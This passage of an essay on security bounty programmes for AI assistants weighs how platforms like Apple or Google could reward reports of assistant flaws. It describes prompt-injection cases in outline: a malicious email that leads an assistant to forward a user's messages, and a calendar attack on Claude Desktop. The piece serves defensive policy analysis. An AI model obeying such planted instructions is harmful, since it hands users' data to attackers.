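Apple and Microsoft could set up a similar program for assistant apps that run on their systems, and Google could revive its own. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic already have bounties and hardly need a subsidy. A platform's money would do more for small developers who write an assistant or an extension, offer no reward and may have no address for reports. Under Google's 2020 rules, a researcher who got no answer from a developer within 30 days could go to Google, which would try to pass the report on. No such route exists for an independent notes extension that runs commands on a Mac.

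The threshold of 100 million installs would exclude nearly all of these products, but Google also used another criterion. During the Covid-19 pandemic, it admitted apps that used its Exposure Notifications system, which warned people that they had been near someone infected (Google, 2021). Those apps qualified because of the sensitive function they could perform, regardless of how many users they had. Apple could similarly cover any assistant that asks for Full Disk Access. Users decide whether to grant that permission, but Apple created it, and making such a powerful permission available gives Apple some responsibility for the programs that receive it.

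Automatic checks would carry over well to ordinary flaws. Wardle found that several assistants trusted programs they shouldn't have, and a platform could look for the same mistake in every assistant it hosts. Google paid double for flaws in code libraries that several companies used, and a platform could do the same for shared components, such as extensions that many assistants load.

Google's design would fail when the developer doesn't think anything is wrong. Because Google generally paid after a repair, a researcher whose report the developer rejected usually got nothing from either Google or the developer. LayerX's calendar attack on Claude Desktop, which Anthropic declined to fix, would have earned no bonus. A platform would have to judge such disputes itself, and Apple, Google and Microsoft all make assistants that compete with the ones they would be judging. An outside panel could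 address that conflict of interest, though I doubt a platform would volunteer for one.

Cost is a smaller obstacle than it seems. By the end of 2021 Google had paid roughly $1.6 million in bounties under the programme, not much more than Meta had paid for Muse alone by November 2026. But few people would look for flaws at Google's old rates, which would have paid $1,000 for showing that a malicious app could make an assistant hand over someone's messages.

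Google's smaller programme, the Developer Data Protection Reward Program, may be just as relevant. It began on the same day as the 2019 expansion. It paid up to $50,000 per report for evidence that an app was using people's data in ways they didn't expect or hadn't agreed to. Google could then remove the app from its store or cut off its access to Gmail. A similar programme could have examined whether Jason Aten had really agreed to let Muse read his messages.

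### Flaws without a definite repair

Kravets sent HackerOne a program that opened a command window with full rights. A reviewer needed to run it only once to confirm the flaw, and could run it again after the update to check whether the flaw was fixed. An attack through an assistant may work on the third attempt and fail on the next ten, so failing to reproduce it is much weaker evidence that the flaw is absent or fixed.

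AI assistants also make it harder to check whether an instruction is authorized. An Android app receives a command from another app as a distinct message, so its developer can make it check the sender's permission before acting. Steam's service could have checked the registry entry in a similar way. An assistant's model receives a stranger's text in the same stream as the user's, and "forward this to the accountant" may be what the user wants or the start of a theft. Google could search a million apps for a missing permission check, but it would have nothing comparable to search for in assistants.

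Then there is the repair. Suppose that a malicious email works on 5% of the assistants that read it, and that retraining the model reduces this to 0.5%. Out of a thousand victims, the attacker now reaches five instead of fifty. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who could get a hundred such emails read by one assistant would still succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%

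The true figure may be lower, because a text that fails once against a model is more likely to fail against it again. A reviewer would need about 600 attempts without a success to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5%, which is a lot of work for a single report.

Conventional repairs can fail too. Someone got around Valve's update within two days, but the bypass was a specific flaw that Valve could fix. If a researcher resends the old email to the retrained assistant and it works once in 200 attempts, the maker could call the report a duplicate, an incomplete repair or an acceptable remaining risk. The attack would not qualify under OpenAI's rule, which requires an attack to work at least half the time. Steam's and Google's rules did not need to cover this kind of case.

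A bonus that depends on a repair, like the one Google paid, would therefore need a different test for assistants. The maker could agree to make a change outside the model, such as requiring the user to confirm before the assistant sends any message to a new address. A reviewer can check that quickly, and it works however often the model follows the email's instructions.
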